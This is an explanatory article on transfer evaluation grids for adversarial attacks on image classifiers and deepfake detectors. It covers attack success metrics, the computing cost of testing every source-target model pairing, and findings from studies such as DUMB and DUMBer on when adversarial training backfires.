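# Transfer evaluation grids for adversarial robustness: choosing source and target models, and the cost of testing every combination

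## What a transfer evaluation grid is

A transfer evaluation grid is a table that records how often attacks made on one machine-learning model also work against another, across many pairings of models. Each attack is an input, usually an image, altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. An input that makes one model fail often makes another fail too, even when the two differ in design and training data. Researchers call this transfer. It matters for security because an attacker who cannot look inside a company's system can still build or download a similar model, develop an attack on it, and send the altered input to the company's system.

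### How an attack works

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave these altered inputs their usual name, adversarial examples, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They could make every image-recognition network they studied give a wrong answer by changing an image in a way that a person could hardly see.

The size of the change needs a limit, because anyone can make a classifier (a model that assigns a label to an input) answer "dog" by painting a dog over the cat. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attack may make. Under the most common rule, the ℓ∞ norm, no colour value may move by more than ε. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each one to shift by up to eight levels. Results at different budgets are hard to compare. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Vulnerabilities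 in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that transfer studies often use 16/255, and argue that at this size an attack may succeed just by spoiling the picture. Their main tests use 4/255.

To find a damaging change within the budget, most attacks use the machinery of training. A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is for a given input and label. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss; an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

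x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each colour value increases the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the full ε. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small change is enough. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the attack shifts the output by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n even when ε stays the same, so it is greater for larger images. With ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph.

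Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Each step has size α, and the attack recomputes the gradient at the new image after each step. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection Π moves it back inside. Runs usually start from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many such points and kept reaching similar loss values, so they proposed it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

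Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, attacked six models that analyze aerial and satellite imagery. They ran PGD for ten steps of 0.5/255 under a budget of 2/255. Ten steps in one direction would add up to 5/255, so projection is needed to keep the perturbation within the budget. FGSM reduced the models' performance scores by 47% to 60%, and PGD reduced them by 85% to 90%.

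### Sources, targets and cells

The source model, which many papers call the surrogate, is the model on which the attacker computes the gradients. The target model, or victim, receives the finished image. Grids include several sources because a real attacker has to guess at the victim's design and training. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tried to test commercial systems but did not know the victim's training data, how balanced the classes in that data were, or the victim's architecture (network design).

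Each cell of the grid combines one attack, one source model and one target model. When the source and target are the same model, the cell is white-box, because the attacker had full access to the model under test. The other cells are black-box. Pairs are ordered, so crafting examples on A and testing them on B is a separate experiment from crafting on B and testing on A. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) used 60 detectors, which gives 60 × 60 = 3,600 ordered pairs for each attack, 60 of them white-box.

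Many grids also include models that have undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial inputs so that the model learns to resist them. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

min over θ of the average, over training examples, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack, a search for the perturbation δ that does most harm. The outer minimisation is ordinary training against whatever the attack found. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a one-step form of this on handwritten digits, and the four error rates they reported for FGSM form a very small grid:

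| Source | Target: standard network | Target: adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% |

The trained network is much harder to attack. Images made on the standard network did it slightly more harm (19.6%) than images made on the trained network itself (17.9%). The white-box attack must therefore have missed some damaging changes that the budget allowed, so a white-box cell can understate a network's vulnerability.

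### What counts as a success

The number in a cell is usually an attack success rate (ASR). Mamede and colleagues define it as the share of inputs that the target classifies correctly before the attack and misclassifies after it. Inputs the target already misclassified therefore don't count as successful attacks.

Suppose a study tests 1,000 images on two targets, and that any image a target already gets wrong stays wrong under attack. Target A classifies 900 images correctly before the attack, which causes it to misclassify 180 of them. Target B classifies 600 correctly, and the attack causes it to misclassify 120. The ASR is 20% for both. If the study counts every wrong answer among the 1,000 images, the rate is 28% for A (280 images) and 52% for B (520 images). B looks far more vulnerable, although the whole difference comes from errors it made before the attack.

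*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes another convention, the "fooling rate", as the most popular measure of transfer. It is the share of adversarial images that fool the target, among those that fooled the source. If 600 of the 1,000 images had fooled the source, and target A got 210 of those 600 wrong, the fooling rate would be 35%. One run on one target can thus yield 20%, 28% or 35%, so readers need to check the denominator before comparing cells from two papers.

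Wang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by keeping only images that every system in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack, so every cell is computed on the same images. This makes the test set smaller and probably easier. Most of the removed images are ones that the weakest model in the grid misclassifies.

### Where the tables come from

The earliest paper on adversarial examples included a transfer table. Szegedy and colleagues crafted images on each of six small digit classifiers and tested them on all six. For two linear classifiers that differed only in one training setting, the error rate was 87.1% in one direction and 11.7% in the other. This comparison was uneven because the images that caused more errors had also been changed more. In another experiment, they scaled the changes to equal size and tested transfer between two networks with the same design but no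 training images in common. The error rates were 43% one way and 27% the other, while random noise of the same size caused less than 3%.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, extended the idea beyond neural networks by comparing five learning techniques, again on handwritten digits. For each technique, they trained five models on separate slices of the data and recorded how often attacks transferred between them in a five-by-five table. Attacks transferred between logistic regression models (simple linear classifiers) more than 94% of the time and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. Across techniques, decision trees were the most vulnerable targets, with error rates from 47.20% to 89.29%, and neural networks were the most resistant, with rates from 0.82% to 38.27%. Attacks made on the decision tree used far smaller perturbations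 than the others, which all matched in size, so the decision tree's row is not comparable with the rest.

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) extended the grid to full-sized image classifiers. They tested all 306 ordered pairs of different models among 18 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The VGG networks, an older and simpler design, were the best sources by a clear margin, while attacks from most other models worked well only within their own family. One-step FGSM transferred better than its many-step version, even though the many-step version was much stronger in the white-box cells, where the source is also the target.

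### Reading one matrix

Yu and colleagues' grid is small enough to read in full. The task is semantic change detection, in which a model receives two images of the same place taken on different dates and must mark where the land cover changed, and from what to what. The attack is PGD with the settings above. Each figure is the percentage by which the model's F-score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, falls under attack, averaged over four datasets. The paper calls these figures attack success rates, but they are not shares of inputs. On one dataset, for example, the F-score of the model BGSNet fell from 53.03 to 3.83, a drop of 92.78%.

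| Source | HRSCD4 | EGMSNet | BGSNet | CPGNet | ChangeMamba | FoBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 | **85.36** | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| EGMSNet | 1.05 | **89.62** | 2.72 | 3.47 | 3.64 | 3.35 |
| BGSNet | 0.59 | 1.94 | **89.20** | 12.76 | 3.55 | 3.05 |
| CPGNet | 0.87 | 3.42 | 26.59 | **89.59** | 7.29 | 6.18 |
| ChangeMamba | 0.76 | 2.92 | 4.72 | 5.82 | **89.69** | 10.34 |
| FoBa | 0.84 | 2.76 | 4.50 | 5.07 | 11.54 | **85.20** |

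Rows are sources and columns are targets. The white-box cells, in bold on the diagonal, average 88.11%, and the other thirty average 4.43%. Some of those thirty are close to zero. When Yu and colleagues randomly shifted the images by up to one pixel, without any attack, HRSCD4 lost 1.41% of its score, more than it lost under any transferred attack.

The largest transfer figure is 26.59%, for attacks crafted on CPGNet and tested on BGSNet. In the reverse direction, it is 12.76%. These two models share an encoder, the component that turns an image into features. The next-largest figures are for attacks between ChangeMamba and FoBa, which also have related encoders. These four figures make up nearly half of the total transfer in the table. Yu and colleagues describe the link between related encoders and transfer only as an association, since they did not measure how similar the models' internal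 features or gradients are.

Transfer is directional, and a strong source model is not necessarily a weak target. CPGNet is the best source, with a mean of 8.87% over the five other models, but BGSNet is the most exposed target, at 7.81%, and ranks only fourth of the six as a source. White-box results are not enough to predict exposure to transfer either, since HRSCD4 fails under direct attack like the others but is barely affected by attacks made on other models. Yu and colleagues caution against treating such low figures as evidence of security, because they did not test attacks designed to transfer, better source models, or attackers who can query the target.

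### Three questions for a grid

Researchers build grids to find the best attack, find the best defence, or measure how exposed a given model is. Each purpose requires a different selection of cells.

To compare attacks, researchers need to test many of them under identical conditions, but they can use few source models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, uses a single network, ResNet-50, as its default source. The targets are five defences, four vision transformers (a newer design), and other networks of the same broad type as ResNet-50. This makes the comparison between attacks fair, at least when the source is ResNet-50.

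To compare defences, researchers keep the attack fixed and vary the defended models. Wang and colleagues tested purifiers, which clean an image before it reaches the classifier, and used the same classifier throughout. They chose a simple attack so that high transfer would point to a weakness the defences share rather than to a clever attack. Where targets differ in how well they resist direct attack, they also divide the transfer rate by the target's white-box rate, because a model that is hard to break with full access will show low transfer for that reason alone.

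Measuring one model's exposure requires filling its column with every source an attacker might plausibly have. Mamede and colleagues do this for each of their 60 detectors, first using all 59 others as sources and then using a stricter pool. The stricter pool leaves out any source that has the target's network design or was trained on all the manipulated images in the target's training set. Researchers disagree about whether to average the column or take its worst case. A single row cannot replace the column because it covers only one source. In Su and colleagues' results, attacks crafted on almost any network other than a VGG would have made most unrelated targets look fairly safe.

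## How the number of runs grows, and which runs cost most

The number of cells in a full grid is the product of four numbers:

cells = tasks × attacks × sources × targets

A task is a separate classification problem, such as telling cats from dogs, with its own data and models. Adding an eighth attack to a study makes the grid one seventh larger. Adding a model increases the number of runs more, because a new model usually serves as both a source and a target. If researchers vary a property in both the source and target models, the formula therefore squares the number of options for that property.

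### Counting the cells in DUMB and DUMBer

Alecci and colleagues varied the three things they had not known about their commercial targets, and named their grid DUMB after them: dataset source, model architecture and class balance. Their training images came from Bing or Google, their networks were AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11, and their training sets had one of four class ratios, from 50/50 to 20/80. That gives 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 models per task. With three tasks (bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women), they trained 72 models. They then ran seven attacks on every pairing within each task:

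3 × 7 × 24 × 24 = 12,096 cells

Adding a third search engine would have increased the number of models per task by half, from 24 to 36, and more than doubled the number of cells, from 12,096 to 27,216.

Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, wanted to know how well adversarial training holds up against transferred attacks. They took the same 24 combinations and trained each in ten ways, once normally and nine times with some form of adversarial training, which made 240 models per task. All 240 served as targets, but only the 24 normally trained models served as sources:

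3 × 7 × 24 × 240 = 120,960 cells

If all 240 targets for each task had also been sources, the number of runs would have been 1,209,600. Marchiori and colleagues varied the training strategy only among the targets, which multiplied the grid by ten instead of a hundred. As a result, none of the attacks come from an adversarially trained model. Their introduction gives 240 as the size of the whole population, but their formula has 240 targets for each of three tasks, which makes 720 models.

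Both studies also tried six simple image edits, such as blurring or adding noise. These need no source model, so the source side varies only in whether the pictures came from Bing or Google. The edits therefore add just 3 × 6 × 2 × 24 = 864 tests to DUMB and 8,640 to DUMBer.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested seven attacks on four medical image datasets at each of five perturbation budgets. It covered every source-target pair among four convolutional networks (16 pairs) and among three vision transformers (9 pairs). This gives 4 × 5 × 7 × 25 = 3,500 cells, compared with 700 for a single budget.

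Training each model more than once takes even more compute. Mamede and colleagues trained each of their 60 deepfake detectors once, so they acknowledge that they cannot tell how much their results depend on chance in training. Training every detector a second time would double the models to 120 and quadruple the ordered pairs from 3,600 to 14,400 per attack.

### Training, crafting and testing

The cell count is a poor guide to cost, because cells share much of the computing behind them. The work divides into three parts:

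- Training: models × training images × epochs (full passes through the training images)
- Crafting: tasks × attacks × sources × images × gradient computations per image
- Testing: cells × images × one forward pass

A forward pass runs an image through the network to get an answer. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass and then a backward pass, which works back through the network from its output. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a backward pass takes between one and three times as much computing as a forward pass, and typically twice as much. One gradient therefore typically takes as much computing as three forward passes.

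Adding targets increases the amount of testing but not the amount of crafting, because the same attacked images can be tested on every target. The table leaves out the simple image edits.

| | DUMB | DUMBer | DUMBer, if all 240 models were also sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models to train | 72 | 720 | 720 |
| Crafted sets of test images | 504 | 504 | 5,040 |
| Cells | 12,096 | 120,960 | 1,209,600 |

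DUMBer has ten times as many cells as DUMB but the same 504 crafted sets (3 tasks × 7 attacks × 24 sources). It also requires training more models.

The papers' settings allow a rough comparison of the computation needed to train the models and to fill the grid, although neither paper makes it. DUMB has 300 images in each crafted set. If DUMBer has the same, filling its grid took about 36 million forward passes. The training sets average about 5,550 images, so training all 720 models for one epoch takes about 4 million gradient computations, equivalent to about 12 million forward passes. Three epochs of training would therefore take about as much computation as filling all 120,960 cells, and networks often train for dozens of epochs.

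Suppose an attack needs K gradient computations per image, and the study has T targets. Crafting one image takes about as much compute as 3K forward passes, and testing it on every target takes T forward passes. The ratio of crafting compute to testing compute is therefore about 3K/T, regardless of the number of sources or images.

One of the two attacks in Mamede and colleagues' study, CW-EOT, has a very large K. It looks for changes that still work after someone slightly rotates, shifts or rescales the image. At each of its 100 steps, it averages the gradient over ten randomly transformed copies, which makes 1,000 forward-backward passes per image. The following estimate comes from their settings and is not a figure they report:

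- Crafting: 60 sources × 2,000 images = 120,000 images. At 1,000 forward-backward passes each, that is 120 million, equivalent to 360 million forward passes.
- Testing: 60 sources × 60 targets × 2,000 images = 7.2 million forward passes.

Crafting therefore takes about 50 times as much compute as testing. Differences in detector size don't distort the ratio, because the same 60 detectors are used for both. The assumption about the backward pass matters more: the ratio falls to 33 if a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass, and rises to 67 if it takes three times as much. The lower figure may be more accurate for efficient code, because Epoch AI's typical backward-to-forward ratio is for training, where the backward pass also computes weight gradients that aren't needed for an attack.

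With a fast attack, however, testing takes more compute than crafting. On the same 60 targets, crafting ten-step PGD examples would take half as much compute as testing them, and crafting one-step FGSM examples would take a twentieth. On DUMBer's 240 targets, testing a ten-step attack takes eight times as much compute as crafting it.

### Steps are a poor unit of cost

Attacks designed to transfer tend to be slow. In *SoK*, a review of black-box attacks that includes new experiments, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note that the more effective ones can need orders of magnitude more computation than simple baselines. One reason, according to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, is that many recent attacks compute gradients for several altered copies of each image at every step. Two attacks that both run for ten steps can therefore need very different amounts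 of computation.

In Curl and colleagues' study, VMI-FGSM, an attack that steadies its direction by sampling nearby images, takes ten steps with 20 samples at each. It needs about 210 gradients per image, against ten for PGD and one for FGSM. With these settings, VMI-FGSM alone accounts for nearly three-quarters of the gradients in the whole study. The average black-box success rates of all six attacks that use a single source model lie between 80.5% and 81.4%, so the extra gradients made a difference of less than one percentage point. That may not hold for working medical classifiers, because the study used networks trained on everyday photographs and did not train them further on the medical images.

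Suya and colleagues argue that comparisons should give each attack equal time instead of equal steps. They ran several attacks for 100 steps and then again for 30 minutes per batch of images. At equal steps, SMI-FGSM was slightly better than MIDI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had the same time. A researcher who has time for only one slow attack could pick the wrong one from a table that compares attacks at equal steps.

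Searching for good attack settings can also take more computation than running the attacks that end up in the grid. Alecci and colleagues tuned each attack on the attacker's own model to find the setting that fooled it most often while keeping the image reasonably similar to the original. For six of the seven attacks, they tried 30 values of ε, from 0.01 to 0.3 in steps of 0.01. For the seventh, DeepFool, they tried 91 values of a different parameter. Each search therefore took 271 trials to choose seven settings. If they repeated the search for every source model, with as many images per trial as in the final sets, they crafted about 39 trial sets for each set they kept.

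### Published GPU-hours

Some papers report their computing time in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour. The clearest account is in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). Its nine models classify rows of a table, such as loan applications, instead of images. Two are foundation models, which learn from large amounts of synthetic data and can then handle a new table without retraining.

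Djilani and colleagues attacked each of nine models directly, saved the altered rows and tested them on all nine. Across three datasets, this filled 243 cells of the transfer table. They list 12 GPU-hours for the direct attacks and no extra compute for the transfer table. A complete attack on one foundation model took about an hour, and more than 90% of that time went to a search that improves its candidates over 100 rounds.

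The expensive part of their study was changing the settings. Repeating the attacks with other perturbation budgets, step counts and amounts of example data took 225 GPU-hours, more than half of the 381 that they itemise. Adversarial training took 24. They give the total as 459 GPU-hours, which is more than the items add up to, and estimate that failed runs and abandoned experiments brought the real figure to about three times that. (They convert 459 hours into 7.65 days, but it is about 19.)

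Crafting takes a larger share of the compute in *ARMOR++* (2026), which presents an attack on deepfake detectors in which language models adjust a mixture of five perturbation methods for each image. The attack takes about 75 seconds per image on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU. Running it on 1,406 images with three random seeds took about 88 GPU-hours, plus 30 for the language models. The whole study took about 540 GPU-hours, more than three-quarters of which went on rival attacks, defences and versions of the method with parts removed. At 75 seconds each, crafting 120,000 images, as many as Mamede and colleagues crafted with CW-EOT, would take 2,500 GPU-hours.

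Training can take longer than both of the other parts. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) compares several attacks that combine source models. The paper's own attack crafts an image in under a second on the same type of card. Another attack, CSA, must first train four source models at 69.6 hours each, or 278 hours in all. In that time, the faster attack could craft about a million images. CSA spends just over half of its training time measuring the gap between training and validation accuracy after each epoch.

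These figures come from different hardware and tasks, so they can't be used to set a standard amount of compute per cell. They do show that the amount depends heavily on what a study already has. Djilani and colleagues had saved their attacks, so testing 243 cells took almost no compute.

### When targets cannot share crafted images

An attacker can reuse one set of crafted images on every target only if the images were made without using the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends an image to the target, adjusts it based on the output, and repeats this until the image works or the allowed queries run out. Each image is crafted for one target, so the attacker must start again for each new one. The total number of crafting queries is therefore attacks × targets × images × queries per image.

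*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, covers 29 query methods. It has 630 evaluations of attacks that receive only the target's predicted label and 988 of attacks that also receive its confidence scores. For each evaluation, it records the success rate and the average and median number of queries.

Hybrid attacks combine the two approaches and are the worst case for a grid. Suya and colleagues describe some that use a source model to find a good starting image and then refine it with queries, and others that use the target's answers to make the source model more like the target. In both cases the result depends on both the source and the target, so every cell needs its own crafting run.

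An attacker can also use queries to build a copy of the target and then attack the copy. Suya and colleagues cite one method, DisGUIDE, that needs at least four million queries for models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. The attacker makes these queries once per target and can then use the copy as a source for any number of attacks.

Alecci and colleagues ran a query attack called Square against their source models and replayed the images on the targets. Used this way, a query attack needs no more crafted sets than any other transfer attack.

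Tuning an attack for each target causes a similar problem. Suya and colleagues found that the best time to stop an attack depends on the target. Against one adversarially trained network, the success rate peaked after about ten steps, although the attack kept making progress on the source model until the end. Against an ordinary network, one attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran long enough.

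Their solution was to test the images from every step. This needs only one crafting run, but testing after each of 100 steps multiplies the number of tests by 100. Reporting the best step would also give the attacker an unrealistic advantage, since a real attacker without access to the target could not know which step that was.

Adversarially trained targets also require a lot of compute because each one has to be trained before anyone can test it. Of DUMBer's 720 models, 648 are adversarially trained, and Marchiori and colleagues trained them from scratch instead of adjusting finished models. A fifth of each training set consisted of altered images. For most strategies, the researchers could make these images in advance. But the adaptive strategy creates new attacks against the model as it learns, so this work has to be repeated for every model. In a grid of this kind, adding a target can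 take far more compute than adding an attack.

### Savings that keep every cell

The simplest way to save computation is to store the crafted images. Mamede and colleagues released all 240,000 of theirs, 120,000 for each attack. Anyone with a new detector can now test it as a target against all 60 sources with 120,000 forward passes per attack and no crafting. Adding the same detector as a source for CW-EOT would first require crafting 2,000 new images, which takes about as much computation as six million forward passes.

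Storing the images can also make the test more realistic. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* notes that several studies test images with fractional colour values, which an ordinary image file cannot hold. It recommends saving them as PNG or JPG files first. JPG compression changes colour values across the whole picture and may remove part of the attack, while PNG only requires rounding to whole values.

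Some measurements don't need repeating for each target. Curl and colleagues used three measures of similarity and distance to assess how visibly each attack changed the images. These measures depend only on the original and altered images, so the team computed them once for each crafted set. By their formula, that means 980 sets instead of 3,500 cells.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, changed an attack called momentum integrated gradients (MIG) so that several budgets could share its gradients. MIG computes gradients at 20 brightness levels between a black image and the picture, then combines them. They found that MIG takes about seven times as long as PGD with 20 steps, so testing five budgets separately would have taken about as long as 35 of those PGD runs.

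Their modified version attacks five copies of the picture together, one for each budget from 1/255 to 5/255. At each step, it computes the combined gradient only for the copy with the largest budget. It uses that gradient to change all five copies, each with its own step size and limit, so running the attack at five budgets takes little more computation than running it at one.

Awad and colleagues compared the two versions on 640 images with two networks, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. The modified attack was stronger than the original at the smaller budgets, which they count as an advantage. This does help an attacker, but it complicates comparisons between results. The shortcut produces a different attack, so a model tested with it at 1/255 will look weaker than one tested with ordinary MIG. They used the modified version only to measure how well models resist direct attack. For transfer, they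 used the original version at a budget of 16/255.

They also ran the modified attack on 1,600 images, compared with 50,000 for PGD. Using fewer images reduces the computation for crafting and testing proportionally and still fills every cell in the grid, but it widens each cell's margin of error.

Awad and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for training. Standard adversarial training with a K-step attack needs K gradient computations to alter a batch of images, and another to update the weights. They used free adversarial training, in which each backward pass both updates the weights and improves the altered images for the next pass. The method repeats every batch several times, four in their case, so that the attack has time to develop. They trained 36 networks this way and paired them with 36 ordinary ones, but still judged that a full grid of 72 × 72 pairs would take too much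 computation.

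## The case for running every combination

Running a full grid lets researchers compare cells that differ in only one property, so they can tell which property changed the result. It can also reveal unexpected failures, which researchers would probably miss if they ran only the cells they thought would matter.

Suppose a team crafts attacks on a ResNet trained on pictures from Google and tests them on a VGG trained on pictures from Bing, and few succeed. The cause could be the change of network, the change of pictures, or both. To find out, the team also has to test the same attacks on a VGG trained on Google pictures and a ResNet trained on Bing pictures. A full grid contains these matched comparisons for every source model. It also shows interactions, where a combination of source and target has an effect that their separate effects don't predict.

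### The eight DUMB cases

Alecci and colleagues sorted their pairs by whether the source and target matched in data source, architecture and class balance. Three properties that either match or differ give eight cases:

| Case | Data source | Architecture | Balance | Targets per source | Pairs per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same | 1 | 24 |
| C2 | same | same | different | 3 | 72 |
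| C3 | same | different | same | 2 | 48 |
| C4 | same | different | different | 6 | 144 |
| C5 | different | same | same | 1 | 24 |
| C6 | different | same | different | 3 | 72 |
| C7 | different | different | same | 2 | 48 |
| C8 | different | different | different | 6 | 144 |

The cases differ in size because each source model can be paired with two other architectures and three other balances, which gives six targets in C4. C1 is the white-box case. C8 is the worst case for the attacker because every guess is wrong. Outside C1, a real attacker would not know which case applied.

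Architecture made the biggest difference. The attacks worked much better in the four cases where the architectures matched (C1, C2, C5 and C6) than in the other four, where some hardly worked at all. TIFGSM, the only one of the seven attacks designed to transfer, did best in most cases. The task also mattered. Attacks transferred poorly between models that distinguished bikes from motorbikes, a task on which the models made almost no mistakes with ordinary pictures. They transferred much better on the harder task of distinguishing men from women, where TIFGSM succeeded almost every time in four of the eight cases.

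Some of the results would have been hard to predict. Alecci and colleagues compared each of the seven attacks with each of six simple image edits, making 336 comparisons per task. The edit beat the attack in 79 comparisons for bikes and motorbikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women. This happened most often when the source and target architectures differed. An attacker who guesses the wrong architecture may do as well with an image editor as with some of the published attacks. However, the most effective edit, covering part of the picture with a black square, also changed the pictures most.

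When a target model had trained on imbalanced classes, the rare class was easier to attack than the common one. The team looked at TIFGSM attacks on the men-and-women models, some of which had trained on four times as many pictures of women as of men. Against these imbalanced models, attacks on pictures of men succeeded whatever balance the source model had trained on, but making a picture of a woman pass as one of a man was very difficult. A single success rate for both classes would hide this difference. It matters in security because attackers want to disguise malware and hate speech, which are usually rare in the data.

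The data source had a weaker effect, which varied by task. Among the men-and-women models with the most unbalanced training sets, attacks did better from Bing-trained models to Google-trained ones than in the other direction. The Google-trained models were also less accurate to begin with. For cats and dogs, the results in the two directions almost overlapped, though Alecci and colleagues report a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01).

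### When adversarial training backfires

Marchiori and colleagues used the same eight cases to test adversarial training. They measured its benefit with the attack mitigation rate (AMR), which is the relative fall in attack success rate (ASR):

AMR = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before

"Before" is the result for a normally trained model, and "after" is the result for its adversarially trained counterpart. An AMR of 100% means training stopped every successful attack, and a negative AMR means the model became more vulnerable. The formula has no lower limit, so the team set one at −100%.

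Adversarial training worked well against strong attacks. The adaptive strategy, which creates new attacks as the model learns, often had an AMR above 60% against attacks that had originally succeeded more than 60% of the time. Most strategies barely changed performance on ordinary images. The exception was training on a mixture of FGSM and PGD images, which lowered the average score by 4.26%.

However, 20.53% of all assessments had a negative AMR, averaging −35.89%. Most of these (72.53%) came from attacks that had originally succeeded no more than 20% of the time, where a relative measure exaggerates small changes. If an attack's success rate rises from 2% to 3%, the AMR is −50%, but in a set of 300 images that is only about three more images. For attacks that had originally succeeded more than 80% of the time, the negative AMRs averaged only −2.72%.

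Some negative results probably come from chance differences in training. If adversarial training had no effect, random variation would still make the AMR negative about half the time. Every model in the DUMBer population has a different configuration, so there are no duplicates to show how much the success rate varies between training runs of the same model. The share of negative results is therefore a poor measure of how much harm adversarial training does, but it is more useful for comparing conditions.

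Marchiori and colleagues conclude that C4 and C8 had the highest rates of negative AMR, at 32.00% and 28.70%. These figures are each case's share of all negative results, and the eight shares add up to 100%. C4 and C8 each contain a quarter of the source-target pairs, so each would have about 25% of the negative results even if they were equally common in every case.

The design makes it possible to correct for this. Dividing each case's share of failures by its share of pairs, then multiplying by the overall rate of 20.53%, gives an estimated failure rate for each case:

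| Case | Architecture | Share of pairs | Share of failures | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | 4.2% | 1.61% | 7.9% |
| C2 | same | 12.5% | 7.45% | 12.2% |
| C3 | different | 8.3% | 10.84% | 26.7% |
| C4 | different | 25.0% | 32.00% | 26.3% |
| C5 | same | 4.2% | 2.17% | 10.7% |
| C6 | same | 12.5% | 7.44% | 12.2% |
| C7 | different | 8.3% | 9.79% | 24.1% |
| C8 | different | 25.0% | 28.70% | 23.6% |

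C3, which looked unremarkable at 10.84%, now has the highest rate, and C8 drops to fourth. Architecture is still the main factor. Adversarial training backfired in about 25.0% of assessments where the architectures differed and 11.5% where they matched. Data source and class balance made almost no difference overall. The rate was 19.7% with different data sources and 21.3% with the same one, and 20.7% with different class balances and 20.0% with the same one.

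This calculation assumes that each case has the same proportion of usable AMR values. AMR is undefined when the original attack never succeeded, because the formula would divide by zero. This is probably more common when the architectures differ, since attacks transfer less well between them. If the team left those results out, C3, C4, C7 and C8 have fewer assessments than the table assumes, and their true failure rates are higher. The gap between matching and different architectures would then be wider.

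DUMBer generates all its attacks on normally trained models, so even in C1 the attacker has access only to an undefended version of the target. The low rate in C1 is therefore not evidence that adversarially trained models resist direct attack.

The same correction is simpler for the nine training strategies and seven attacks, because each strategy and each attack has an equal number of tests. Training on FGSM images backfired most often, in about 27% of assessments, followed by salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white dots) at 26%. The curriculum strategy, which gradually strengthens the attack, backfired least often, at 14%. Adaptive training was one of the best strategies overall, but it still backfired in about 23% of assessments and had the worst average negative AMR, at −52.56%. Among the attacks, the estimated rate of backfiring was 35% for DeepFool and 32% for Square, but only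 9% for FGSM.

### The same cases in deepfake detection

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied this approach to five detectors of manipulated faces. They trained each detector once normally and 11 times with adversarial training, then tested all 60 resulting models on 32 sets of images, for a total of 1,920 evaluations. Two of the sets contained ordinary images. The other 30 came from running three attacks on each of the five normally trained detectors, using two image collections. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which was designed to fool deepfake detectors and also targets patterns in an image's frequencies.

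The team kept class balance fixed, which left four cases. The table shows the attack success rate for some of the training strategies, averaged over the three attacks:

| Training | C1 | C3 | C5 | C7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| All three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
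| All three attacks, crafted on several detectors | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Training on all three attacks cuts the success rate from 85.7% to 1.1% in C1 but raises it from 53.0% to 59.1% in C5. A team that tested only C1 would have had no reason to suspect the increase in C5. The 1.1% also depends on using the same attacks in training and testing. When Serrano and colleagues left one attack out of the training and then tested it, its success rate in C1 was between 29.7% and 35.7%.

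In DUMB, C5 and C7 mean that the source and target models trained on different data. Serrano and colleagues use these labels differently. They trained every detector on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and manipulated face videos, and for C5 and C7 they kept the same detectors but attacked images from another collection, Celeb-DF-V2. For the normally trained detectors, C5 is a white-box test on unfamiliar images, because the source and target are the same model.

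Every source model had trained on the defender's dataset, so the results don't support the team's conclusion that an attacker can succeed without access to the defender's data distribution. They do show that adversarial training on one collection of images may not protect a detector on images from another.

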